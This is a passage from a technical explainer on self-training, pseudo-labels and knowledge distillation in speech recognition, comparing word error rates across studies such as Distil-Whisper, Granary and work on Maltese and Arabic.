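Unlabeled audio also exposes the student to speakers and recording conditions that the gold data lacks. Higuchi and colleagues had gold transcripts for only 100 hours of audio, all of it clean. When they added 500 hours of noisier audio to 360 hours of clean unlabeled audio, WER fell only from 9.6% to 9.2% on clean test recordings, but from 22.6% to 18.1% on noisy ones. More audio of the same general kind also helps. When Xu, Likhomanenko and colleagues increased the amount from 860 to about 55,000 hours, WER fell from 10.69% to 7.90%.

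The student may also need more capacity than the first model. A network trained on ten hours of gold transcripts memorizes them easily, so developers use heavy dropout to limit this. But heavy dropout also prevents the network from making full use of hundreds of hours of new audio. When Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues reduced dropout from 50% to 10% at the start of self-training, WER on noisy development recordings was 14.0%, compared with 17.7% when they left dropout unchanged.

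In an experiment with 960 hours of gold transcripts and 60,000 hours of unlabeled audio, Park and colleagues made each student after the first larger than its teacher. WER on noisy test recordings fell from 4.1% for the initial model to 3.4% for the last student. The researchers didn't report results for students of constant size, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the larger networks.

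Pretraining on unlabeled audio can provide part of the benefit of self-training, because both use the same recordings. Xu, Baevski and colleagues took wav2vec 2.0 models pretrained on 960 hours of audio and ran one round of self-training on the same audio. With ten minutes of gold transcripts, WER on noisy test recordings fell from 10.8% to 7.2%. With 100 hours of transcripts, WER stayed at 5.0%, but it fell from 4.0% to 3.6% when both steps used 53,000 hours of unlabeled audio.

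With the ratio instead fixed at 8.6 hours of unlabeled audio per hour of gold transcripts, self-training gave a similar gain, between 6% and 11%, at every scale from ten minutes of gold transcripts to 100 hours. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the ratio of unlabeled audio to gold transcripts, and having many gold transcripts doesn't by itself make self-training useless.

### How errors confirm themselves

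Self-training can also make a model more confident in its mistakes. If the teacher always transcribes "ferry" as "fairy", the student learns this error and repeats it in the next round of labels. Training the student on distorted audio doesn't correct the error, because the student learns to transcribe "ferry" as "fairy" in noisy audio too.

The first model's quality therefore matters, especially when there are few gold transcripts. Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues started self-training at different points in the initial training. The table shows WER on noisy development recordings.

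| Gold transcripts | WER when self-training began | WER at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 91% | 56.8% |
| 10 hours | 73% | 26.5% |
| 10 hours | 60% | 14.0% |
| 10 hours | 55% | 13.7% |
| 100 hours | 80% | 7.8% |
| 100 hours | 33% | 7.5% |

A model that started self-training too early never recovered when it had only 10 hours of gold transcripts. With 100 hours, even a model that got most words wrong when it started self-training ended up almost as good as one that had trained for longer first. The gold transcripts remain part of the training data, and 100 hours of them were apparently enough to correct the early mistakes.

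Pseudo-labels can also contain many errors when the speech is hard to recognize. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Score Guided Incremental and Speaker Adaptive Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Elderly Speech*, fine-tuned Whisper on interviews from dementia assessments, with gold transcripts for 10% of the speakers. They ranked each remaining speaker's recordings by confidence. In the most confident fifth, 6.7% of the words in the pseudo-labels were wrong, compared with 63.8% in the least confident fifth.

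When Deng and colleagues trained on all the labels at once, WER fell only from 24.4% to 23.4%, compared with 20.4% for a model trained on gold transcripts for everyone. They then added the recordings in steps, starting with the best fifth, and had the latest model relabel each group before adding it. With four of the five groups, WER fell to 22.5%. Adding groups in random order gave 23.0%, so the order of difficulty accounted for about half of the additional gain. By the time the model relabeled the worst fifth, the error rate of those labels had fallen to 56.1%, but adding them brought no further improvement.

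### Collapse into silence

The loop can also fail completely. If a model begins to omit words, its labels become shorter, and the next version omits more. Eventually it outputs nothing, and an empty transcript is very easy to learn. In slimIPL's experiments with 10 hours of gold transcripts, training without a cache collapsed in this way, sometimes suddenly, but training with a cache of at least ten batches did not. Manohar and colleagues found the same danger when a moving-average teacher followed its student too closely. They recommend a half-life of at least 1,000 training steps, meaning that a student version's weight in the average takes at least that long to halve.

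Recordings without speech can cause a slower decline. An empty label is correct for these recordings, but Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues noticed that the ones in Fisher led the model to produce more and more empty labels towards the end of training. The problem disappeared when they removed these recordings.

Confidence filters don't reliably catch empty labels. Park and colleagues' fifth model gave one long recording in the development set an empty transcript with a high confidence score. This is why Kahn and colleagues' separate checks for repeated and unfinished transcripts are useful.

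The form of the labels also matters. The labels so far have been hard labels, each a single transcript. A soft label contains the teacher's probability for every possible token, so it can show that "fairy" was almost as likely as "ferry". Likhomanenko, Collobert and colleagues expected this extra information to help slimIPL, but training became unstable, and the model often ended up predicting CTC's blank at every time step. With 100 hours of gold transcripts, the best version trained with soft labels alone had a WER of 9.5% on noisy test recordings, compared with 8.2% for hard labels. With 10 hours, they couldn't train a model on soft labels alone.

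The loss function may be responsible for the collapse. With soft labels, it compares teacher and student separately at each time step, and the two agree perfectly if both always predict a blank. With hard labels, the CTC loss requires the student to produce a whole transcript in the right order. Soft labels from a fixed teacher didn't cause a collapse, so the problem arises only when the teacher changes along with the student. Several attempts to keep the probabilities away from the blank only delayed the failure. Mixing in hard labels worked best, bringing WER down to 8.7% with 100 hours, but this was still slightly worse than using hard labels alone.

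### When further rounds add nothing

Even a stable self-training loop eventually stops improving the recognizer. With 100 hours of gold transcripts, the fifth of Park and colleagues' six models was the best. Xu, Likhomanenko and colleagues trained a new model from scratch on the final labels from their iterative method, and it performed about the same as the original. With 100 hours of gold transcripts, the new model had a WER of 8.87% and the original 8.83%. With 10 hours, the new model had 25.62% and the original 25.69%, so the original had already learned what the labels contained.

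Self-training can stop improving a recognizer even when the same audio could still improve it. With the same 10 hours of gold transcripts and the same unlabeled audio, SlimIPL reached an error rate of 14.0% on noisy development recordings, where the iterative method had stopped at about 26%. Repeated self-training can settle on poor labels that a different network or training schedule would have avoided.

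### Self-training in 2026

Developers can now start with much stronger models, and some have returned to a single round of self-training. In *StreamHear*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One trained recognizers that transcribe speech as it arrives. They fine-tuned a teacher, which processes each recording in full, on 11 to 25 hours of speech with gold transcripts. They then used it to label 19 to 63 hours of similar audio and trained a streaming student on both sets. On bank calls, the student's WER was 9.80%, compared with 10.68% for a student trained on the gold transcripts alone and 8.85% for the teacher.

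The student came close to the teacher on all four test sets but never beat it. Its word error rate was within 0.11 points of the teacher's on the unlabeled training audio from three public collections, and 0.4 to 0.95 points higher on new recordings from all four collections. The student had learned to reproduce the teacher's transcripts without improving on them, but its task was also harder because it had to start transcribing each sentence before the sentence ended.

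Confidence filtering never helped in these experiments. WER on a set of company earnings calls was 6.92% when the model was trained on the most confident quarter of the labels and 6.63% when it was trained on all of them. Park and colleagues had also found that filtering stopped helping when they moved from 100 to 960 hours of gold transcripts. With the better first model, even the unfiltered transcripts had a WER of only about 3%. Filters seem to be most useful when the teacher is poor, as with Kahn and colleagues' noisy audio.

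Researchers still study continuous labeling for settings where recordings must stay on users' devices. *A Practical Recipe for Semi-Supervised Federated ASR*, by researchers at Apple, simulates this setting with public datasets. Each simulated device trains a copy of the model on its own unlabeled audio and sends only the model changes to a server, which holds the gold transcripts. Earlier work avoided generating labels with each device's current model because the models might diverge.

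In the simulation, this arrangement failed when the server never trained on the gold transcripts between rounds. When the server trained on them after about one round in ten, WER on noisy audiobooks was 12.8%, and when it did so after at least one round in five, WER was between 10% and 11%. With this server training, the device's own model produced better labels than a shared teacher because it had already adapted to the speaker. On TED talks, for example, WER was 11.6% with the device's own labels and 12.6% with the shared teacher's.

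Strong distortions can also make training collapse. This happened when the server masked too much of the gold-transcribed audio, and at that stage the models' only errors were missing words. Before the researchers adjusted the masking and batch size, a model that started from audiobooks learned TED talks successfully, but one that started from TED talks failed on audiobooks. When the first model was strong but the new audio was unfamiliar, starting with the shared teacher and switching later worked best. For a model trained on 960 hours of audiobooks and then adapted to volunteers' recordings, switching after 2,000 rounds gave a WER of 19.7%, compared with 20.9% when using the shared teacher throughout.

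## When do machine-made transcripts work better than human ones?

In self-training experiments on audiobooks, students usually did worse than models trained on gold transcripts of the same audio. Hwang, Sim and colleagues at Google found the opposite for voice search in *Pseudo Label Is Better Than Human Label* (2022). They trained a streaming recognizer on 575,000 hours of English with what they call human labels, and it had a word error rate (WER) of 5.9% on spoken searches. When they used a teacher's transcripts instead of these labels, the same design reached 5.1%.

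The teacher's own WER was about 4%, so the student learned more from machine transcripts than from the original labels but didn't outperform its teacher, as in the invented project C. The teacher had 600 million parameters and processed each recording in full, while the student had 155 million and could use at most 0.9 seconds of audio beyond the current moment. On a second test, mostly of natural conversation, the student's WER fell from 3.2% to 2.6%. Users who compared the two versions preferred the one trained on pseudo-labels by 30 to 8, so the gain probably didn't come only from matching the references' style more closely.

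Google's teacher had a much better start than the audiobook teachers, many of which had learned from 10 or 100 hours of gold transcripts. It had trained on labels for all 575,000 hours and on another 1.15 million hours without transcripts. Two rounds of self-training then lowered its WER from 4.3% to 4.0%, and a third did not improve it.

### Consistency

Hwang and colleagues argue that the teacher's labels are better and more consistent than human ones. Suppose 60% of transcribers write "wifi" and 40% write "wi-fi". The recording doesn't reveal who transcribed it, so even an ideal student has an average loss of 0.67 on this word. A teacher trained on the same transcripts learns the same 60–40 split, but it always outputs the more probable form, "wifi", so the student's loss on the word can fall to almost zero. Scattered mishearings disappear from the labels in the same way.

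An ideal student model would output the most probable form anyway. But a small model may use some of its limited capacity to predict differences between transcribers that are unrelated to the audio.

The large model also improved when it relabeled its own training audio. Its WER was 4.1% with the new labels and 4.3% with the original ones. Teacher and student were the same network, so a larger teacher can't explain this gain. More consistent labels could explain it, but Hwang and colleagues didn't measure how consistent or accurate either set was. Their method also discards recordings that the teacher transcribes with low confidence, which may have removed some unusable audio.

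### How human were the human labels?

People had transcribed only about 133,000 of the 575,000 hours. The other 440,000 or so were YouTube audio labeled by a partly automatic process that included a confidence filter. The 5.9% baseline therefore came from training on both human transcripts and these partly automatic labels.

The pseudo-label student also started from the finished baseline, so it had more training than the baseline. When the researchers continued training the baseline with a method that directly reduces the expected number of word errors, its WER fell from 5.9% to 5.5%. The student's advantage over this stronger baseline is 0.4 points, down from 0.8.

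Another experiment used only voice searches. When the teacher relabeled the 27,000 hours that people had transcribed, the student again reached 5.1%. It reached 5.4% with 900,000 hours of untranscribed voice searches and 5.5% with 150,000 hours of more recent ones. Hwang and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the type of audio, to which the small model was more sensitive than the large one. The teacher may also have labeled the first set best because it had already trained on human transcripts of those recordings, in which case its labels would partly be a cleaned-up version of the human ones.

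### Millions of machine-labeled hours

Machine transcripts are also cheap. Gaido, Papi and colleagues (2024) used Whisper large-v3 to transcribe 441,000 hours of speech in European Union languages for their *MOSEL* collection. They estimate that this would cost a little over $100,000 on rented computers, or about 23 cents per hour of audio. At that price, developers can label far more speech than people could transcribe.

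OpenAI had already done this on a larger scale with *Whisper* large-v3. According to its model card, large-v3 was trained on 1 million hours of audio with weak transcripts and 4 million hours that large-v2 had labeled. It makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across a wide variety of languages. The two models are the same size, so large-v3 outperformed its teacher without extra capacity.

But large-v3 differed from large-v2 in more than its labels. It was trained on about 50% more weakly transcribed audio, divides sound into 128 frequency bands instead of 80, and has a separate language token for Cantonese. It also made two passes through 5 million hours of audio in training, so it processed two to three times as much as large-v2 did. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates these effects.

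In *Conformer-1*, Zhang, Chkhetiani and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of the amount of machine-labeled audio more directly. At the transcription company AssemblyAI, they trained a recognizer on 57,000 hours of mostly human-transcribed speech and used it to label up to 520,000 hours of public audio. They then trained new models on the original data plus varying amounts of the machine-labeled audio. One model processes complete files, like the original recognizer, and a smaller one works in real time.

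| Pseudo-labeled hours added | WER, complete files | WER, real time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 11.9% |
| 20,000 | 8.3% | 10.9% |
| 70,000 | 7.9% | – |
| 120,000 | 7.7% | – |
| 250,000 (complete files) or 270,000 (real time) | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| 520,000 | 7.7% | 9.0% |

The larger model, which transcribes complete files, stopped improving at around 100,000 hours of audio, while the smaller real-time model still benefited from the last 250,000. Normally a larger model can use more data. The researchers suggest that this happened because both models learned from the same labels, which were much better than what the real-time model could produce alone but only slightly better than the larger model's own output. If so, better labels would let models benefit from more audio.

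The larger student had an error rate of 7.7%, against its teacher's 8.7%. The real-time student improved more but was still slightly worse than the teacher. Conformer-1 beat competing services on all of the company's six test sets except the one full of numbers. Zhang, Chkhetiani and colleagues suspect that their pseudo-labels and filters caused the weaker result on numbers. If a teacher often gets numbers wrong, using it to label more audio only adds more examples of the same mistakes.

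The amounts of pseudo-labeled speech used in training have since grown much larger. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes recognizers from Alibaba whose audio encoder was first trained on about 40 million hours of pseudo-labeled speech, mostly in Chinese and English. That is nearly 60 times the size of Whisper's original training set. The report doesn't name the model that produced the labels. Alibaba then combined the encoder with a pretrained language model, trained the combined system further on audio, images and text, fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of speech, and applied reinforcement learning using about 50,000 recordings.

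The larger of the two models has an error rate of 5.9% on recordings of Chinese meetings, compared with 19.1% for Whisper large-v3. On FLEURS, a collection of read sentences, its average error rate across 12 widely spoken languages is 4.9%, compared with 5.3% for Whisper. Across 30 languages, however, Whisper has the lower rate, at 8.2% against 12.6%. The many hours of Chinese and English evidently didn't make up for having less speech in other languages. Because the model went through many later training steps, it is impossible to say how much of its success in Chinese comes from the pseudo-labels.

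### Agreement between recognizers

To improve the labels for its next model, Universal-1, AssemblyAI had two recognizers transcribe each recording and discarded the recording if the WER between the two transcripts exceeded 20% (Ramirez, Chkhetiani and colleagues, 2024, *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR*). This was meant to keep the new model from learning the biases of any one recognizer, and it left 1.62 million hours in English, Spanish, German and French. The company also had 188,000 hours of human transcripts, but these contained more mistakes than expected, so it checked them against recognizers too.

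The method resembles the 1997 caption filter, but uses a second recognizer instead of a captioner. It can only catch mistakes that the two recognizers don't share. If both write "fairy" for "ferry", the error passes. The 20% threshold also lets through a transcript in which the recognizers disagree on one word in every sentence.

Bhogale, Mehendale and colleagues tested a much stricter filter on Hindi in *Empowering Low-Resource Language ASR via Large-Scale Pseudo Labeling* (2024). They trained a network with two decoders, a CTC decoder and a transducer, on 2,531 hours of transcribed speech. From 28,616 hours of YouTube audio, they kept only the segments for which both decoders produced identical text, which left 4,862 hours. Two further checks, one on the model's confidence and one on whether the audio and text have similar meanings, reduced this to 1,840 hours.

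They then retrained the network with different versions of the pseudo-labels and tested it on two hours of new YouTube recordings.

| Training data added | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 33.3% |
| One decoder's transcripts, unfiltered | 28.8% |
| One decoder's transcripts, filtered by meaning | 26.0% |
| Transcripts on which both decoders agree | 25.0% |
| Agreement and further checks | 24.7% |

Even the unfiltered transcripts helped, and the agreement filter nearly doubled the gain. The test set was only two hours long, so the final 0.3-point difference could be chance. On existing Hindi benchmarks from other sources, average WER stayed at 11.9%, so the benefit was limited to speech like the new audio. Reviewers checked 500 of the final labels and found no errors in 325 and only minor spelling errors in another 110.

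The two decoders share an encoder, so they are less independent than separate recognizers. If the encoder loses the difference between two sounds, neither decoder can recover it. Requiring strict agreement also favors easy speech, as it does with captions.

Alibaba's speech team instead used agreement between recognizers to select difficult speech. *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) describes selecting recordings on which three outside recognizers nearly agreed with one another (WER below 5%) but the team's own model produced output that differed from theirs by more than 10%. The final stage of training includes 20,000 of these hard cases. When the three outside systems are right, each such recording corrects a mistake that the model currently makes.

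### Who labeled NVIDIA's training data?

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports an average WER of 8.1% for NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 and 9.9% for Whisper large-v3 on 25 languages, nearly all of them European. Zolkepli also notes that Whisper generated the transcripts in Granary, the collection on which NVIDIA trained Canary. That would mean Canary outperformed the model that transcribed its training data, with fewer parameters (about 1 billion against 1.55 billion).

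Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025) confirm most of this in *Granary*. They started with over a million hours of audio from three collections and kept 643,000 hours.

| Collection | Hours kept | Origin of the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| YODAS (YouTube videos) | 192,172 | Whisper large-v3 |
| YouTube-Commons | 122,475 | Whisper large-v3 |
| MOSEL (European Parliament recordings and audiobooks) | 328,591 | Mainly Whisper large-v3 |

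The researchers replaced the YouTube videos' existing captions with Whisper's transcripts because they considered the captions unreliable. Whisper processed most of the audio twice, first to identify the language and then to transcribe it. For about 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, the team used a small Parakeet model, also from NVIDIA, to divide the recordings and skipped the second pass. It is unclear from the paper which of the two models produced the final text for the audiobooks. After filtering, a Qwen language model corrected punctuation and capital letters. The team kept the corrected version unless more than 5% of the characters differed from Whisper's, so the language model may also have changed some words.

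Large-v3 had itself learned mostly from large-v2's labels, so Canary is a third-generation recognizer. Of the three models, only large-v2 learned entirely from web transcripts.

Koluguri and colleagues compared their Granary labels with those in MOSEL by training identical small recognizers on European Parliament recordings from each set. In English, 14,000 hours from Granary gave an average word error rate of 12.57% on a standard set of benchmarks, and 23,500 hours from MOSEL gave 12.68%. In Croatian, 2,100 hours from Granary also did slightly better than 2,700 from MOSEL. Whisper large-v3 generated both sets of labels, so the difference comes from how the researchers cut the audio, ran the model and filtered its output. The experiment doesn't show how human transcripts of the same speech would have performed.

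In *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025) also trained Canary on 227,000 hours of audio with human labels, 13% of a 1.7-million-hour total that includes translation data. They added 36,000 hours of audio without speech, partly to counter hallucinations that Whisper's labels might have passed on. After the main training, they fine-tuned the model on a selection of better data, which consisted of the human-labeled collections and Granary's YouTube recordings.

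| Test | WER before fine-tuning | WER after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, 25 languages | 11.03% | 8.40% |
| English benchmarks | 8.36% | 7.15% |
| Multilingual LibriSpeech, 5 languages | 7.21% | 7.27% |
| CoVoST2, 13 languages | 8.31% | 8.85% |

If Whisper's average of 9.9% is for FLEURS or similar recordings, Canary was worse than its teacher before fine-tuning and better afterward. But the human-labeled data includes FLEURS's training set, and the fine-tuning schedule gradually gave it more weight. Some of the gain on FLEURS probably comes from learning its sentences and conventions. The same fine-tuning raised the error rate on CoVoST2.

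Fine-tuning on the human-labeled collections added more varied speech as well as more accurate transcripts. For most of the 25 languages, over 95% of the transcribed speech came from the European Parliament, where people speak differently than in everyday conversation. NVIDIA's smaller Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 was trained similarly, first on about 660,000 hours of mostly pseudo-labeled speech and then fine-tuned on 7,500 hours from the human-labeled collections.

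Canary thus outperformed Whisper with the help of Whisper's labels, human transcripts and a narrower task (25 languages instead of 99). Separating the effects of these three factors would require training Canary without the human-labeled data, or fine-tuning Whisper on that data.

### Languages with few human transcripts

Of the EU languages it supports, Whisper performs worst on Maltese. Gaido and colleagues measured a WER of 80.8% for large-v3 on Maltese recordings by volunteers and 73.8% on FLEURS. They still used the model to label 9,100 hours of Maltese parliamentary audio. A model trained only on the 16 hours of available human transcripts failed to learn the task. A model trained on both those transcripts and the pseudo-labels had a WER of 39.4% on the volunteers' recordings and 38.9% on FLEURS.

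Two simple filters then lowered these rates to 23.8% and 24.5%. One removed the 23% of the audio in which Whisper detected a language other than Maltese. The other removed transcripts with signs of hallucination, such as words repeated many times. On the volunteers' recordings, the final student made less than a third as many errors as the model that had labeled nearly all of the student's training data.

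A model can apparently still learn a great deal from such poor labels, perhaps because many of Whisper's mistakes in Maltese are scattered. But the student had two other advantages. Its encoder came from a recognizer trained on 4,000 hours of transcribed English, and its 16 hours of human transcripts seem to have come from the same two collections as the tests. Whisper was not fine-tuned on those 16 hours. Fine-tuning it on them would show how much of the gap they explain.

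Salhab, Elghitany and colleagues trained an Arabic speech recognition model from scratch without human transcripts in *Advancing Arabic Speech Recognition Through Large-Scale Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025). Several existing recognizers transcribed 30,000 hours of speech in short segments. The researchers call these labels weak, but they are pseudo-labels in the sense used here because recognizers produced them. For each segment, the researchers chose the transcript that needed the fewest total edits to match the others. For example, given "the ferry leaves", "the fairy leaves" and "the ferry leaves now", they would choose the first because it needs two word edits and the others need three each. They discarded segments if the recognizers disagreed too much or if a language model assigned the text a low probability.

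About 15,000 hours remained. The team ran the process twice, adding the newly trained model to the group of labelers and dropping Whisper because it hallucinated. The resulting CTC model had an average WER of 26.7% on six Arabic test sets, compared with 34.7% for the best openly available model and 36.9% for Whisper large-v3.

The researchers still used a development set with gold human transcripts to choose their filter thresholds, and at least some of the recognizers that labeled the data had presumably been trained on human transcripts. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of one of these recognizers, a private system, so it is unclear whether the student outperformed its best teacher or the combined labels.

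The gains were also uneven. On a collection of mostly Saudi speech, the new model had a WER of 27.7%, compared with 47.3% for the best open model, and this gap accounts for about 40% of the average improvement. The two models were almost equal on Common Voice. The new model's advantage may therefore come largely from training on more dialects.

It still had a WER of 60% on Casablanca, a collection of eight dialects. *Munsit at NADI 2025 Shared Task 2* (Salhab, Sait and colleagues, 2025) trained a similar model on the same 15,000 hours for a dialect recognition competition, then fine-tuned it on the 3,000 best hours of pseudo-labeled speech and on Casablanca's human-transcribed training set. The model won with an average WER of 35.7%, ranging from 20.7% for Jordanian to 59.0% for Mauritanian speech. The two test sets may differ, but the size of the drop suggests that even a small set of human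 transcripts can help greatly with dialects that the teachers handle badly.

### How many human transcripts are still needed?

Once Google had a strong teacher, it needed few human transcripts to train the next model. Hwang and colleagues replaced some of the large model's pseudo-labels with the original human transcripts and measured WER on voice searches. WER was 4.1% with pseudo-labels alone, 4.0% with 1,000 hours of human transcripts, 4.2% with 4,000 hours and 4.3% with human transcripts only. The streaming student did equally well with 1,000 hours of human transcripts and with none. The researchers still recommend keeping a few, because a series of models trained only on one another's output can reinforce its own mistakes.

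Other developers rely more heavily on human transcripts. Ramirez and colleagues drew examples from their human-transcribed data 1.5 times as often as from their pseudo-labeled data. Human-transcribed speech therefore made up about 60% of the training examples, but only 10% of the available hours. They based this ratio on preliminary experiments and guesses about data quality, so it may not be the best one.

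Machine transcripts are most likely to work better than human ones when the teacher has already learned from many human transcripts of similar speech and the student is a weaker model. It also helps if the human transcripts were made carelessly or follow different conventions. LibriSpeech's transcripts come from printed books and leave a teacher little to correct, which may be one reason gold transcripts did better in the audiobook experiments. No project described here has compared careful human transcripts with a strong teacher's output on the same varied audio, using identical students with equal training.

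For a language like Maltese, with only 16 hours of human-transcribed speech, pseudo-labels could help even if they were less accurate than human transcripts. When the model producing the pseudo-labels is consistently wrong, as it may be with numbers or a dialect that was rare in its training data, a small amount of human transcription would probably help more than another 100,000 hours of pseudo-labeled speech.

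## When does a smaller distilled model beat its teacher?

Large speech recognizers are slow and expensive to run, so developers often distill them by training a smaller student model to reproduce the larger teacher's outputs. The usual aim is to lose as little accuracy as possible, but some students make fewer errors than their teachers.

### How Distil-Whisper works

In *Distil-Whisper*, Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023) shrank Whisper large-v2 from 1,550 million parameters to 756 million and limited it to English. They copied the teacher's whole encoder into the student and kept it fixed during training. They cut the decoder from 32 layers to two, which began as copies of the teacher's first and last layers. The encoder runs once per segment of audio and the decoder once per token, so a short decoder saves a lot of time. The student was 5.8 times as fast as the teacher on short clips.

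The training audio came from nine public collections with about 21,000 hours of transcribed English. Large-v2 transcribed all of it again, and the student's loss had two parts:

L = L(pseudo-label) + 0.8 × L(KL).

The student's training loss has two parts. The first is the usual cross-entropy on the teacher's transcript. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for every possible next token, so the student also learns from soft labels. In short training runs, adding the second part lowered the word error rate (WER) on new kinds of recordings from 7.7% to 7.4%.

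Gandhi and colleagues also filtered the pseudo-labels. They compared each one with the collection's own transcript, which they treated as gold, and dropped the clip if the WER between the two exceeded 10%. This removed 45% of the clips. They used the gold transcripts to select the student's training data, but never as its targets.

### Short clips and long recordings

On short clips from four collections that were not in the training data, the student had an average WER of 10.1% and the teacher 9.1%. On 11 test sets from the same collections as the training data, or similar ones, the student was ahead, with 12.8% against 13.9%. These are some of the individual results:

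| Test recordings | Similar to training data | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CallHome telephone calls | Yes | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| TED talks | Yes | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| LibriSpeech, noisier audiobooks | Yes | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Common Voice, volunteers reading sentences | Yes | 10.4% | 12.9% |
| SPGISpeech, company earnings calls | No | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| CHiME-4, news sentences read in noisy places | No | 11.8% | 14.0% |
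| FLEURS, read sentences | No | 4.2% | 6.3% |

The student made fewer errors than its teacher on telephone calls, meetings and talks, but more on people reading aloud, even when it had trained on similar readings. Conversations leave more room for differences in transcription style, such as whether to write down a repeated word. The teacher's error rate was 12.0% on short TED clips but 4.4% on whole TED talks, so many of its errors on the clips probably came from how they were cut or transcribed. The student may have learned those conventions.

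On long recordings from four new collections, the student had a word error rate of 11.6%, slightly lower than the teacher's 11.7%. It substituted more words than the teacher (5.3 per 100 words in the reference, compared with 3.9), but inserted fewer words that nobody had spoken (2.1, compared with 3.3) and left out slightly fewer (4.2, compared with 4.5). On excerpts from *The Late Show*, which are full of uncommon words, the student substituted more than twice as many words as the teacher and had a higher error rate, 7.8% compared with 6.3%.

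Whether the student wins also depends on how the teacher transcribes long recordings. In this comparison, both models used a fast method that cuts the audio into overlapping chunks, transcribes each one separately and joins the texts where they match. Whisper's original, slower method transcribes the recording in order, using the timestamps the model has just predicted to decide where the next segment begins. With this method, the teacher's WER was 10.4%, below the student's 11.6%.

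Gandhi and colleagues tuned the chunk length for each model. On a validation set of TED talks, the teacher did best with 30-second chunks (4.8% word error rate, or WER) and the student with 15-second chunks (4.2%). With 30-second chunks, the student's WER was 7.4%, probably because its training clips averaged only seven seconds. On the TED test talks, the student (3.7%) beat even the teacher's slower method (4.0%). The student's training data included TED talks.

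### What did the gold transcripts contribute?

To choose the filter's threshold, Gandhi and colleagues trained several students for a shorter time, with these results on validation recordings:

| Maximum WER between pseudo-label and gold transcript | Clips dropped | WER, familiar collections | WER, new collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 6% | 13.5% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 12% | 13.3% | 7.4% |
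| 20% | 24% | 13.1% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 45% | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| 5% | 60% | 12.6% | 7.3% |

The teacher's error rate was 12.8% on the familiar collections and 5.3% on the new ones. In these runs, the student was two percentage points worse than its teacher on the familiar collections without a filter, and slightly better with the 10% filter.

More than half of the filter's benefit came from dropping the worst 6% of the clips. Their pseudo-labels were almost entirely wrong, and a rough check without gold transcripts might have caught many of them. Tightening the threshold from 80% to 10%, which requires accurate transcripts, lowered WER by another 0.9 points on familiar collections but by only 0.1 on new ones. A strict filter keeps the clips where the teacher's output matches the style of the collection's transcribers. The student may have learned that style through the filter, which would help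 only on tests from the same collections.

Results from students with more decoder layers support this interpretation. A student with 16 decoder layers had a WER of 11.3% on familiar collections, 1.5 percentage points lower than the teacher's. On new collections, its WER was 5.4% and the teacher's was 5.3%. Students with eight, four and two layers also did better than the teacher on familiar collections and worse on new ones. A student that had learned to correct its teacher's transcription errors in general should have done better on both.

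A more recent student learned directly from gold transcripts. In *ASKD-Whisper*, Lee, Kim and Chun (2026) kept the encoder of Whisper large-v3 frozen and gave it a new three-layer decoder. They trained this decoder on about 1,600 hours of speech with gold transcripts, and at first also trained it to match the teacher's probabilities. They gradually reduced the teacher's influence, then replaced it with the student's own earlier predictions. The student averaged 6.37% WER on five test sets, compared with the teacher's 7.44%.

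All five test sets come from collections in the student's training data, and the whole average gain comes from one of them, the AMI collection of meetings, where the student's WER was 10.6% against the teacher's 16.0%. The student was slightly worse than the teacher on both sets of audiobooks and on two other collections it hadn't trained on (9.59% against 9.54%, and 10.2% against 10.0%). CrisperWhisper, a full-size Whisper fine-tuned to transcribe every spoken word, had a WER of 9.89% on AMI, so much of the student's gain on AMI may come from matching the style of the reference transcripts.

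Using their full method, Lee and colleagues trained a smaller student that beat its teacher, Whisper small, on earnings calls, with a WER of 11.8% compared with 13.0%. The teacher was still useful, because a student trained without it had a WER of 16.8%.

### Larger gains in Arabic

The gains are much larger where the teacher is poor. In *To Distill or Not to Distill?*, Waheed, Kadaoui and Abdul-Mageed (2024) applied the Distil-Whisper method to Arabic, again with large-v2 as the teacher. Their best student kept all 32 encoder layers and 16 of the 32 decoder layers. It trained on about 500 hours of audio, from which they removed only the clips whose pseudo-labels differed from the gold transcripts by more than 80%.

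The student averaged a WER of 45.0% across ten test sets, compared with the teacher's 55.1%. Five of the sets were existing benchmarks, mostly in Modern Standard Arabic (the language of news and official documents) but also in Egyptian and Moroccan dialect. For the other five, native speakers transcribed dialogue from television series in dialects that the researchers excluded from training.

| Test recordings | Teacher | Student |
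|---|---|---|
| FLEURS | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| Common Voice | 19.6% | 17.1% |
| Broadcasts, mostly standard Arabic | 26.5% | 19.7% |
| Jordanian television | 42.3% | 41.6% |
| Palestinian television | 51.1% | 51.4% |
| Egyptian collection | 53.0% | 40.7% |
| Emirati television | 63.8% | 53.5% |
| Yemeni television | 77.3% | 63.5% |
| Moroccan collection | 99.2% | 76.6% |
| Algerian television | 106.4% | 74.6% |

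More than half of the average gain comes from the Moroccan and Algerian recordings, on which the teacher had almost completely failed. The student still makes about three errors for every four words on these recordings, so its transcripts of them are unusable for most purposes.

### Filtering without gold transcripts

Many languages have few gold transcripts to filter with. *uDistil-Whisper* (Waheed, Kadaoui and colleagues, 2024) tested filters that need none. One transcribes the same audio with a second recognizer, Meta's SeamlessM4T, and drops the clips whose transcripts differ most from the teacher's. Another uses SONAR, a model that converts both speech and text into vectors, and drops the clips whose audio vector least matches the vector of the teacher's transcript. Each filter removed about 27% of the clips, close to the gold filter's share.

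The table gives average WERs for students with 32 encoder layers and 16 decoder layers, trained on about 100 hours of audio before filtering.

| Model | Five benchmarks | Saudi speech | Five television dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 41.9% | 69.8% | 68.2% |
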